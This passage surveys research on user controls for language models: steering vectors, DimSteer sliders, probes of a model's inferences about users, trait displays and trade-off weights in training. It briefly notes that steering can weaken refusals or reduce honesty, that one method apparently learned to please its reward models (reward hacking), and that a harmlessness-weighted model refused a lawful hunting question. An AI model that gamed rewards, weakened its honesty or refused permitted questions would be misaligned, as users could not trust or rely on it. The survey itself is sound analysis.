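Steering did badly in the first large comparison, *AxBench* (2025). Wu, Arora and colleagues tested a dozen ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring each of 500 concepts into their answers. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the question and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

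Prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering method, which Wu and colleagues designed, averaged 0.543, and the simple difference between averages scored 0.239. Features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate directions, called features, without labelled examples. Prompting also did much better on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, which suggests that it would be even harder to beat on today's largest models.

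Later work narrowed the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) shows that sparse autoencoder features can come close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute, if researchers choose and label the features more carefully. That is a big improvement, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting.

Heyman and Vandeputte went further by imitating what a prompt does inside the model. Their method acts on every layer and learns how strongly to adjust the activations at each token, based on the activations there. It scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, where prompting scored 0.731, and 1.120 on the larger one, where prompting scored 1.075. However, the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

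Yang and colleagues examined such costs in October 2026. They tested 23 methods on the same two models, adding tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. These are some of their results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
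|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Vector generated from a description (HyperSteer) | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The simple vector's loss of relevance also rose from 0.27 to 0.61 when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, while the loss for prompting rose from 0.11 to 0.20.

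Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts are entangled inside the model.

These results may understate how well steering would work for the sliders people want. Both comparisons took their 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, and many are oddly specific. Fan and colleagues considered one of them, "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", unsuitable. Steering does better on broad traits. When Xu and colleagues tested general personality goals on Gemma 2 9B, steering with the difference between averages scored 3.10 out of 4, the same as a prompt with three examples and slightly higher than a plain prompt, which scored 2.99.

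More importantly, the judges in these comparisons scored how clearly a trait came through, not whether it matched a requested amount. A method that always made answers extremely warm would score very well, although it would be useless to someone who wanted to make a letter slightly warmer. The main argument for a slider is that it offers the degrees in between, and there is less evidence for that. Bo and colleagues' nearly straight lines are encouraging, and Hoppe and colleagues found that each trait rose steadily with the strength, but neither team checked whether a number written into the prompt would have done as well.

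Steering can be combined with prompting, as Heyman and Vandeputte did for instructions about format and language. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of the instructions with prompting alone and 93.1% with both, with almost no loss of coherence. Mistral 7B improved from 61.8% to 85.5%, but its coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5. For a preference control, these results suggest using words for what the user can state exactly and a steering vector for the rest.

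### Public tools and closed models

The best-known public demonstration of steering is Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, turned it up, and let the public talk to the modified model for about a day. When people asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The effect was funny because Anthropic had set the feature far higher than anyone would want in an assistant. Users had no slider to change the setting.

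Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of open models, lets visitors search for a feature by its label, turn it up or down, and compare the steered answer with the ordinary one. AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2. In December 2024, the startup Goodfire launched Ember, a service that offered developers something similar for larger Llama models.

These tools suit researchers and curious people better than someone who wants a warmer email. The features are whatever the autoencoder happened to find, and their labels are often too narrow or misleading. People with some programming skill can make their own vectors using code that Yang and colleagues released for all the methods they tested. An eight- or nine-billion-parameter model fits on one good graphics card. Hoppe and colleagues used a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card.

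Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't steer those models this way. Steering requires a program to read and change the activations while the model runs, but the companies run these models on their own servers, and users and outside developers send text in and get text back. This is also why nearly all the evidence on steering comes from models with nine billion parameters or fewer. Bo and colleagues had to exclude closed models for this reason, and they asked participants to judge the controls rather than the quality of the answers.

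The companies could offer such sliders themselves, as Golden Gate Claude showed. They would have to test each one for side effects on safety as well as style, because steering can change how readily a model refuses harmful requests. They would also have to decide which directions to allow, because reversing the vector that makes a model more honest makes it less honest. Hallucination, sycophancy and power-seeking were among the traits that responded best in Bas and Novak's tests. A company could avoid the worst of these problems by offering a few tested traits with fixed limits, but users could then adjust only the traits the company had chosen.

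## Controls and displays drawn from the model's internal state

A program that can change a model's activations can also read them, so designers can get options from the model itself rather than from a company's menu or the user's words. Some interfaces built this way offer sliders for the ways a model's drafts tend to vary. Others display the model's inferences about the user, or predict how a chatbot will behave under a set of instructions.

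### Sliders made from 30 drafts

DimSteer, which Mallavarapu and Gu presented in October 2026, builds its sliders from a model's alternative drafts. If someone asks for a brief, urgent message calling teammates to help with a crashed system, the model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes 30 drafts, and DimSteer looks for patterns in how they differ.

It first averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens of a draft, so that each draft becomes a single list of numbers. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. If $h_i$ is the list for draft $i$ and $\bar{h}$ is the average of all 30, the first direction is the vector $v$ of length 1 that makes this sum as large as possible:

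$$\sum_{i=1}^{30} \big((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

If each draft had only two activations, and the drafts ranged from 1 to 9 on the first but only from 4 to 5 on the second, $v$ would point almost entirely along the first. The next direction is the one at right angles to $v$ that captures the most remaining variation. DimSteer keeps up to three directions.

These directions have no names yet, so the program lines up the 30 drafts along each one and gives examples from both ends to another model, Llama 3 8B, which returns a one- or two-word label and identifies which end has more of that quality. The urgent message produced sliders for urgency, formality and directness, while a description of a thunderstorm produced "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance". The user sees example text from both ends beside each slider.

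A rule removes duplicate labels. If two labels share four letters in a row, it keeps only the one that accounts for more variation. It would drop "Politeness" if "Directness" were already there, because both end in "ness". But it kept both "Vivid" and "Sensational" for a description of a night market.

Moving a slider adds its direction to the model's activations, like any steering vector, and the model writes a new draft. The program scales the change to the length of the activations, $\lVert h \rVert$:

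$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, (\alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \alpha_3 v_3)$$

Each $\alpha$ runs from −1.5 to 1.5, so a slider at either end adds a vector 1.5 times as long as the activations. The directions are at right angles, so they don't overlap the way Hoppe and colleagues' vectors for extraversion and openness did, but the qualities may still mix in the text.

Users can also type the name of a missing quality. Llama 3 then writes contrasting descriptions of it, and the program uses them to make an ordinary steering vector in about 20 seconds.

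### What 16 writers made of it

Sixteen people, all regular users of AI writing tools, revised five drafts with DimSteer and the same five by prompting. Half started with DimSteer and half with prompting. Both interfaces used the same model and could highlight the differences between drafts. The ratings below are medians on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Prompting | DimSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
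| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Average minutes per task | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Median changes per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| People who felt more in control | 7 | 9 |
| People who would choose it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

All 16 participants were faster with the sliders, even though each new draft took 15 seconds to appear. Someone who made four or five changes would spend about a minute waiting in a task that lasted just over three minutes. Participants found the work much easier with the sliders but didn't feel reliably more successful. No independent readers judged the texts, so it isn't known whether they were better or worse.

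Participants' comments help explain why 15 of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to request the same changes themselves. One person wanted the thunderstorm to feel more intense and uncomfortable and liked the dissonance slider, saying, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". In other cases the slider only supplied a better word, as when someone who had asked for "more seriousness" recognised formality as what they meant.

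Other evidence suggests that the sliders were less surprising than the figure of 15 out of 16 implies. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) had already tested the discovery method by asking eight people which sliders they would like for various prompts. Of the labels for the top two directions, 72.8% resembled something these people had requested. The matching was fairly loose, since "snarkiness" could count as "sarcasm" and a label could match a request from any of the eight people. But in a later test, people who saw a list of DimSteer's labels said they would have thought of about half of them. One prompt in the main study also contained the word "urgent", so its urgency slider can't have been very surprising.

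The 15 people may have meant that they wouldn't have typed those requests, rather than that the ideas were new to them. That would still be a benefit, but a smaller one.

### What the comparison leaves out

DimSteer accepts both typed instructions and slider input, but Mallavarapu and Gu told participants to rely on the sliders so that they could measure the sliders' effect separately. This makes the time saving harder to interpret. A person with three sliders runs out of things to try sooner than a person with a text box, and may stop earlier for that reason. The restriction probably also reduced support for DimSteer somewhat, since several participants wanted to use both.

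The study also had no handmade sliders for comparison. A designer could have labelled three sliders "formality", "enthusiasm" and "directness" without sampling any drafts, and those sliders might have saved just as much effort. The closest thing to a test is a small comparison in which eight other people saw DimSteer's three labels for a prompt beside three suggested by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI chat model. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 cases. They found individual labels from the two sources useful about equally often (78 and 81 times out of 96), but DimSteer's were more often both useful and unexpected (28 times against 16).

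This is only suggestive. GPT-5.6 Luna was asked for controls that a writer might want, which invites familiar answers, and asking for less obvious ones might have closed the gap. People were also judging words on a list, and a word like "Dissonance" may sound intriguing whatever the slider does.

More fundamentally, the method finds only qualities that vary among the 30 drafts. If the model opens every draft with a compliment, no slider for compliments will appear. Many complaints about chatbots concern habits like this. The user would have to notice the habit and type a name for it, which the sliders were supposed to make unnecessary.

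In preliminary experiments, Mallavarapu and Gu found that vectors made from contrasting examples had stronger effects than the discovered directions. Discovery could still help to choose the qualities, and they suggest using the drafts to find out which ones matter for a prompt, then making a vector from contrasting examples for each.

### The model's guesses about the user

A chatbot's answers can also depend on what it infers about the user, which may include things the user never stated. In 2024, Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard beside the chat that displays the model's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The estimates update during the conversation, and users can change them to alter how the chatbot responds.

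The dashboard reads these guesses with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict an attribute from a model's activations. It is hard to know where in the conversation to look because, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes, a model's inferences about the user aren't stored at any fixed token. Chen and colleagues solved this with an unfinished sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", which makes the model produce a guess at a known place. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) later used the same sentence to study how stereotypes affect these guesses.

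In Chen and colleagues' user study, people liked seeing the model's internal state, and the dashboard helped them expose biased behaviour and feel more in control. Feeling in control is weak evidence by itself, since sham controls can produce the same feeling. Exposing bias is a more concrete benefit, because someone can change the gender setting, repeat a question and compare the answers.

It is less certain that such a dashboard measures the right thing. Viegas (2024), one of its designers, raised this problem in a talk with the example "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe predicts a wealthy user, but it might be detecting the words rather than the model's estimate of the user. Testing a message such as "My boss owns a Rolls-Royce" would help distinguish the two explanations.

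In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on requests that began with an explicit statement about the user worked poorly on real conversations, which seldom include one. They scored the probes against the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on explicit statements, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored about 0.7.

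They didn't test TalkTuner itself. But a display that works well for people who state their age could be wrong much more often for people who don't. Users would have trouble noticing that the display was at fault, because a wrong guess by the model looks the same on the screen as a guess the probe has misread. If the dashboard shows a 25-year-old user as over 60, either could be the cause. Correcting the setting makes sense only if the model guessed wrongly.

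Changing one of the model's guesses about a user can change other guesses too. Holmov and colleagues compress the activations into 128 numbers that summarise what the model has inferred about the user. They train this summary by inserting it into a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation, until the copy gives the same answers about the user. Editing the summary for Llama 3.1 8B changed the intended guess in 78% of tests, compared with 21% when they steered the activations directly. It also changed 37% of the guesses about the other 12 attributes they tracked, compared with 13% for random changes. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a higher level of education suggests a higher income. But a user who corrects their age probably doesn't want the model to change its guess about their gender as well.

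In one of their examples, lowering the user's inferred income moves travel advice towards cheaper options. Bo and colleagues' slider from budget to luxury has a similar effect but is a much more direct control. With the income setting, a well-paid person who likes hostels would have to choose a falsely low income, which could affect other answers. Settings like these are better for correcting a wrong assumption about the user than for stating a preference.

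Other methods also show people what a model has inferred. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a second network that gives written answers to questions about a model's activations, so the designer doesn't need a separate probe for every attribute. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) shows people inferences that a model draws from their exported chat history, without using activations.

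### Predicting how a custom chatbot will behave

People who design their own chatbots usually have to talk to them to find out what effect their instructions had. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents a display that predicts a chatbot's traits before the first message. It covers eight pairs of opposing traits, including empathetic and unempathetic, honest and sycophantic, and truthful and hallucinatory.

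They made a vector $b$ for each pair by subtracting average activations, as in the last section, but used it to measure the activations instead of changing them. The program runs the user's instructions through Llama 3.2 3B, takes the activations $a$ at the last token and calculates how far they extend along the vector:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

With a vector of (2, 0) and activations of (1.5, 4), the score is 3/2 = 1.5. The program then divides this score by the highest score that Karny and colleagues obtained from instructions written to show the trait as strongly as possible. If that highest score was 3, the display shows 50%. The traits appear as wedges around a circle, with longer wedges for higher scores.

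As a check on the scores, Claude Haiku wrote instructions asking for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. The display is therefore weaker for sycophancy and hallucination, two of the traits that users would most want a warning about.

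Eighty people then each designed a chatbot for emotional support, and 42 of them saw the display. Before seeing anything, everyone predicted the traits their instructions would produce. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that Karny and colleagues could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more honest, encouraging, empathetic and funny, and less sycophantic and serious, than the scores indicated.

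The scores come from the model's activations and not from what the chatbots said, so this finding shows only that participants disagreed with the display, which could have been wrong. Their predictions rose and fell with the scores for all 15 traits, so they mostly disagreed about how strong each trait was. Part of the disagreement may come from the scales. Participants rated each pair from 0 to 10 with no definition of a 10, whereas 100% on the display meant the most extreme instructions that Karny and colleagues had tried. Instructions for an ordinary, kind chatbot would score well below 100%, so the person who wrote them would seem to have overestimated the chatbot's empathy.

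People liked the display, rating its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again 6.05. But they wrote about as many versions of their instructions (1.64 on average) as people without it (1.58), and their finished chatbots had similar scores. They were also no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour.

After chatting, people with the display rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the other group. This is weak evidence for Karny and colleagues' conclusion that the display increased trust. The group with the display was already slightly more trusting before seeing it, and the change from before to after didn't differ significantly between the groups. Trust was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance, at p = 0.042. If there were no real effects, at least one of ten independent comparisons would reach significance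 about 40% of the time.

If the effect is real, higher trust with no change in behaviour could be harmless. Both groups rated their satisfaction with their chatbots at about 6 out of 7, so perhaps there was little to fix and the display correctly reassured people. But a technical-looking chart might make people trust a chatbot whatever the chart shows. A study could settle this by giving some people the chart for a different chatbot.

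An accurate display should sometimes lower people's trust in the chatbot. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw that the chart didn't show them as a priority, and then received false information from the chatbot. The chart was a useful warning, but the participant could act on it only by rewriting the instructions and hoping the chatbot would change. Karny and colleagues suggest letting people adjust the traits directly, which would turn the display into a set of sliders.

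In their follow-up, *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) keep the chart on screen during the chat, update it after every turn, and add a panel that tracks how selected traits change. They report that this made users better calibrated about how a chatbot's behaviour drifts. People may learn more easily from a chart when they can compare it with a reply they have just read.

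### How far to trust the labels

All these interfaces label a direction in a model's activations with an ordinary word. The label can be wrong in several ways, and some of DimSteer's labels were barely informative. One slider for a team announcement was called "Tone", so users couldn't tell from the label what moving it to the right would do.

The best evidence for such labels comes from Mallavarapu and Gu's earlier study. People compared texts that the program had steered towards opposite ends of a direction, and they rated the label mostly or highly accurate 75.6% of the time. When the researchers repeated the discovery process with nine sets of drafts, 82.5% of the labels reappeared among the top two directions for the same prompt. So the labels aren't arbitrary, but some might change if a writer generated a new set of sliders for the same prompt.

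How well the method works also depends on the model. For DeepSeek 7B Chat, whose main directions mostly reflected structure and formatting, only 35.3% of the labels matched something people had asked for, about half the rate for Qwen3.5-4B. Even for the better models, a direction labelled "vivid" might partly be a direction for longer drafts, because the researchers didn't control for length.

The earlier study wrote its labels from steered text, so each label described what steering did. DimSteer instead writes them from the original, unsteered drafts at either end of the range. Its labels therefore describe drafts whose activations are naturally high or low along a direction, and may not describe what happens when a program pushes the activations along that direction, often much further than they would go by themselves.

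*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows how much the effect of steering a feature can differ from what its label suggests. One feature in the small model Qwen3 1.7B is most active when the model explains that it's only an AI, so the obvious label is "AI disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Turning the feature up made the model sound like a contemplative philosopher, and at the highest setting the disclaimers disappeared entirely, although the label suggests they should have become more common. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, with the disclaimers replaced by a voice that spoke as "we" when the feature was turned down.

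It isn't clear how common such reversals are. A search of 50 features in the Qwen model found no other coherent case, but the text had already deteriorated at the strengths where one might have appeared. Common checks for loops and abnormal length missed this deterioration, even in some text whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. A developer who relied on those checks could set a slider's limits too wide.

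Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite earlier studies with similar findings. One found that even confident explanations of individual neurons gave little information about what the neurons caused. Another found that the features that respond to a concept in a text are rarely the ones that make a model write about it.

Better labelling does help. Jørgensen and Hansen test each feature as a detector on texts that already have labels, and give it a label only if it is active in most of the texts with that label and in few others. This test still measures when a feature is active rather than what it does, but it is stricter than reading a few examples that strongly activate the feature, and it contributed to the improved steering scores described earlier.

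A slider's label can be accurate but leave out some of what the slider changes. DimSteer's users gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 for whether the labels described the changes, but 4.5 for whether the sliders changed only what the labels described. The second rating wasn't reliably above the midpoint of 4. A designer could write each label from drafts generated at the slider's actual limits and list the other things that changed, such as length. Many participants were already checking for changes themselves: 13 of the 16 used the view that highlights differences between drafts, and nine kept it open the whole time they were using the sliders.

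## Trade-off weights learned in training

Some side effects are hard to avoid because the goals conflict. A more detailed answer is usually longer, so a user who wants both detail and brevity has to trade some of one for the other. Developers can train a model to let the user set how much each goal counts, for example 70% for detail and 30% for brevity.

This training needs a score for each goal. A reward model is a model that scores answers, and developers usually train one on people's judgements of example answers. If $r_1$ is an answer's score for detail and $r_2$ its score for brevity, the total reward is a weighted sum:

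$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ usually add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. They are different from the weights inside a neural network, which are also called parameters.

### How a model learns to follow the settings

In *SteerLM*, an early method, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) started with conversations that people had already rated for qualities such as humour, creativity and toxicity. They trained one model to predict these ratings on a scale from 0 to 9 and used it to label a much larger set of conversations. They then trained a second model to write an answer from a question and a line of scores, such as "toxicity:0, humor:9". Users could then type in the scores they wanted. NVIDIA, where the method originated, later released a model with settings for creativity, complexity and verbosity.

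These scores are targets rather than weights, so a user can request top scores for two goals that conflict. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method also didn't enforce the requested scores. Its revised version generates several answers to each question and trains the model towards those that better match the requested scores.

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate copy of a model for each goal, then averages the copies' parameters in the proportions the user wants. For example, with weights of 0.75 on detail and 0.25 on brevity, a parameter that is 2 in the detail model and 4 in the brevity model becomes 2.5. Averaging works because the copies start from the same trained model and stay close to it. In tests on summaries, the blends did about as well as models trained separately for each weighting, though slightly worse on news and slightly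 better on Reddit posts.

More recent methods put the weights in the prompt and train a single model to act on them. *Conditioned Language Policy* described a general way to do this in 2024. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), Lee, Cho and Park begin each prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Reward models score the model's answer for each goal, and the weighted sum of those scores is the model's reward. The same answer can therefore earn a high reward with one set of weights and a low reward with another.

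Without this training, the numbers have little effect. When Lee and colleagues gave the same prompts to the untrained Llama 2 7B, its answers barely changed. The trained model's answers covered a range four to five times as wide, even for a pair of goals it hadn't been trained on. This may be why "formality: 2/7" had such a weak effect in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the model had no training in what the number meant.

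Training mostly on balanced trade-off weights worked well for harmlessness against helpfulness but badly for humour against helpfulness. Lee and colleagues' program therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights that the model currently handles worst. Training took about 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 19 for Rewarded Soups and 102 for training a separate model for each of 11 weightings.

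### Why a smooth slider can produce a sudden change

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question, and the reward models score them like this:

| Answer | Detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.45 |

If $w$ is the weight on detail and $1 - w$ the weight on brevity, the total rewards are:

$$R_A = 0.2 + 0.7w \qquad R_B = 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad R_C = 0.45 + 0.2w$$

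A and B tie at $w = 0.6$, where both score 0.62. B scores higher below that point and A scores higher above it. A user who drags the slider from 0 to 0.59 sees no change, but moving it just past 0.6 replaces the whole answer.

C never wins, although it is briefer than A and more detailed than B. On a graph of the two scores, an answer between A and B can win only if it lies above the straight line that joins them. At C's level of detail, that line is at a brevity of 0.575, but C's brevity is only 0.45. If it were 0.65, C would win at weights between 0.5 and 0.64. *ParetoHqD* (2025) warns that the best available trade-offs in language model training may curve inwards like this, in which case only the extremes win.

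Real models are usually less abrupt, because they choose among many possible answers at random and because training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, give a formula for the simplest case. If $p_0$ is the original chance of an answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the new chance is proportional to:

$$p_0 \, e^{R/\beta}$$

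If the original model gives A, B and C equally often and $\beta$ is 0.05, the chances are:

| Weight on detail | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 2% | 5% |

Moving the slider from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the chance of A by 68 percentage points, while moving it from 0.8 to 1 adds only about 6. The chance of C, the compromise, never exceeds 16%, so someone who wants it will mostly get one of the extremes.

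Researchers appear to disagree about whether weights can reach every compromise. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) states that fixed weights provably miss some of the best trade-offs, so it changes the weights during training. Jiang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions and with the penalty above, some weight will reach each of the best trade-offs. The results differ partly because Jiang and colleagues' result is about average scores. A model that gives A three times in eight and B otherwise averages 0.65 for detail and 0.575 for brevity, which is better than C. But each letter is still either A, the long one, or B, so the better averages don't help a person who wants one moderately detailed letter.

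Other rules can select C. One is to set a minimum for one goal and maximise the other, as *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) does. A minimum brevity of 0.4 rules out A, and C scores higher than B on detail. This is also close to how people talk ("as much detail as you can fit on a page").

Another rule, Chebyshev scalarisation, compares each answer with the best available score for each goal and picks the answer whose largest shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.35 for C, so C wins. In a simple test environment, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that this rule reached several trade-offs that weighted sums missed, but not all of them. Training with such rules can be difficult. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried a smooth version of the maximum and found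 no setting that was stable across its test environments.

In some published examples, the model's answer changes abruptly with the settings. Asked for a joke, Dong and colleagues' model told one with humour set to 9, but at 6 or lower it answered, "I don't know any jokes". Lee and colleagues asked their model which animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. Lee and colleagues show only these three settings, so it isn't clear where the refusals begin between equal weights and full weight on harmlessness.

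### How closely answers follow the weights

Most published tests check whether a higher weight on a goal leads to a higher score for it. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the order of the requested weights with the order of the results, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect match. Their model, which takes the weights in its prompt, scored 1.00. Rewarded Soups averaged 0.98, and Rewards-in-Context, a 2024 method that writes target scores into the prompt, averaged 0.85.

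These numbers are impressive, but a slider can order the results perfectly and still be nearly useless. If five evenly spaced settings produced detail scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.89 and 0.90, the measure would be 1, even though almost all the change happens between the third and fourth settings.

Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, to summarise Reddit posts at six evenly spaced weightings of quality against factual faithfulness, and measured the steps between neighbouring results. The largest step was on average 5.9 times the smallest. With Rewarded Soups it was 161 times the smallest, though blending may work better on larger models like the one Rame and colleagues used.

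To fix this, they measure how far the results move between settings, then choose new weights that make the steps more equal. This lowered the ratio to 2.9, though it varied a lot between batches of prompts. A designer could do the same for a slider, so that its midpoint gives a result halfway between the extremes, even if the weight there isn't 0.5. But this wouldn't supply missing compromises like C.

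How evenly the results are spaced also depends on training details. He and colleagues used a simple game in which a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood, and found that training on a weighted sum often let one goal dominate. Jiang and colleagues used the same game with a different set-up and found that evenly spaced weights gave fairly even results, with the largest step 1.75 times the smallest.

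Dong and colleagues' settings moved results in the intended direction, but only slightly. They gave their model 100 prompts likely to provoke offensive answers and measured the toxicity of its replies with a separate classifier. Average toxicity rose from 0.063 at a setting of 0 to 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. More than half of the increase came in the first third of the scale. A small effect may be welcome for toxicity, and they suggest developers could limit which settings ordinary users can change.

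Using the same reward models for training and testing may also make a setting look more faithful than it is. Lee and colleagues rescored existing answers with reward models that had not been used in training. Their own method stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context, which had done well on the original scores, did very badly. It had probably learned to produce answers that those particular reward models scored highly, rather than to be harmless or helpful.

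None of these tests shows whether users would get what they meant. Dong et al. had 12 people compare their model's answers with other chatbots' answers, but only for overall preference, not for how well they matched the settings. He et al. acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence than their reward models. There seem to be very few studies, if any, in which people set such weights to get an answer they want.

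### What a weight of 0.3 means

The same weight means different things in different systems. In a weighted sum, 0.3 is a goal's share of the total reward, while in Rewarded Soups it is one model's share of the blended parameters. He et al. also penalise their model when its scores differ too much from the requested weights, so in their system 0.3 is partly a target score.

Even in a plain weighted sum, the weights set an exchange rate between goals. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a trade-off as how much someone must gain on one goal to make up for a loss on another. With weights of 0.3 on detail and 0.7 on brevity, a loss of 0.1 in brevity requires a gain of about 0.23 in detail. These are points on the reward models' scales, which users never see. If a developer doubled all the scores for detail, the same weights could select a different answer.

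A person's answer to "How important is detail to you?" is therefore a poor guide to the right weight. Someone who thinks detail and brevity matter equally would probably choose 0.5, which selects B in the example above. But the three answers in that example differ by up to 0.4 in detail and up to 0.6 in brevity. If the person cares equally about those two differences, the weights should be 0.6 on detail and 0.4 on brevity, because 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6. A and B are then equally good.

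People don't seem to make this adjustment well. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, people ignored the range of possible outcomes when they rated importance directly. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tested two other ways of finding people's weights and found that people adjusted to the range, but too little. With a chatbot, the range can change with every question, because the amount of detail can vary more in an explanation of a tax law than in an answer about when a train leaves.

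*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on what chatbot users know about their own priorities. It analyses data from 1,396 people who rated the importance of seven qualities from 0 to 100 and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. The average importance ranged from 54 for reflecting the person's values to 90 for helpfulness. Converting these averages into weights that add up to 1 gives values between 0.10 and 0.16, close to the 0.14 each quality would get if all seven counted equally. Ratings like these are a poor guide to what people would give up, because people can rate everything as important.

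Still, people who said they cared more about a quality tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it. But their stated priorities barely predicted how they responded to measurable features meant to represent those qualities, such as cautious phrases for safety. Length was the feature most strongly associated with higher scores, though it wasn't one of the seven qualities.

People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less credit for length, but ratings of the seven qualities didn't predict how much credit people gave. A length setting might therefore capture a preference that a weight on "helpfulness" misses. The data are from late 2023, when the median answer was only 57 words long, so people may value extra length less now.

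Users might find it easier to correct weights than to set them from scratch. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method that infers people's priorities from their choices, describes those priorities in plain language and lets people edit the description. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, these edits improved predictions of the participants' other choices. The experiments did not test whether a chatbot would follow the edited priorities when writing an answer.

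## Choices, edits and examples in place of descriptions

People who can't say how much detail they want can often say which of two answers they prefer. They can also correct a draft or provide something they wrote themselves. A system that learns from these choices, edits or examples doesn't need users to describe their preferences, but it has to infer them.

### What one choice tells a system

The usual mathematical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each option has a hidden value to the user. If those values are $u_A$ and $u_B$, the chance that the user picks A is:

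$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

The chance that a person picks option A over option B depends only on the difference between their values. If the values are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's value is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. The model therefore allows for people sometimes picking the option they like less, mostly when the two values are close.

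A system can predict how a user will choose between answers they haven't seen by describing each answer with a few features and giving the user a weight for each feature. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which meals were described by how spicy and how plant-based they were, each from −1 to 1. Suppose a user's weights are 2 for spice and 1 for plants. A hot lamb curry at (0.8, −0.5) is worth 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.1, and a mild lentil salad at (−0.6, 0.9) is worth −0.3. The difference is 1.4, so the user should pick the curry about 80% of the time.

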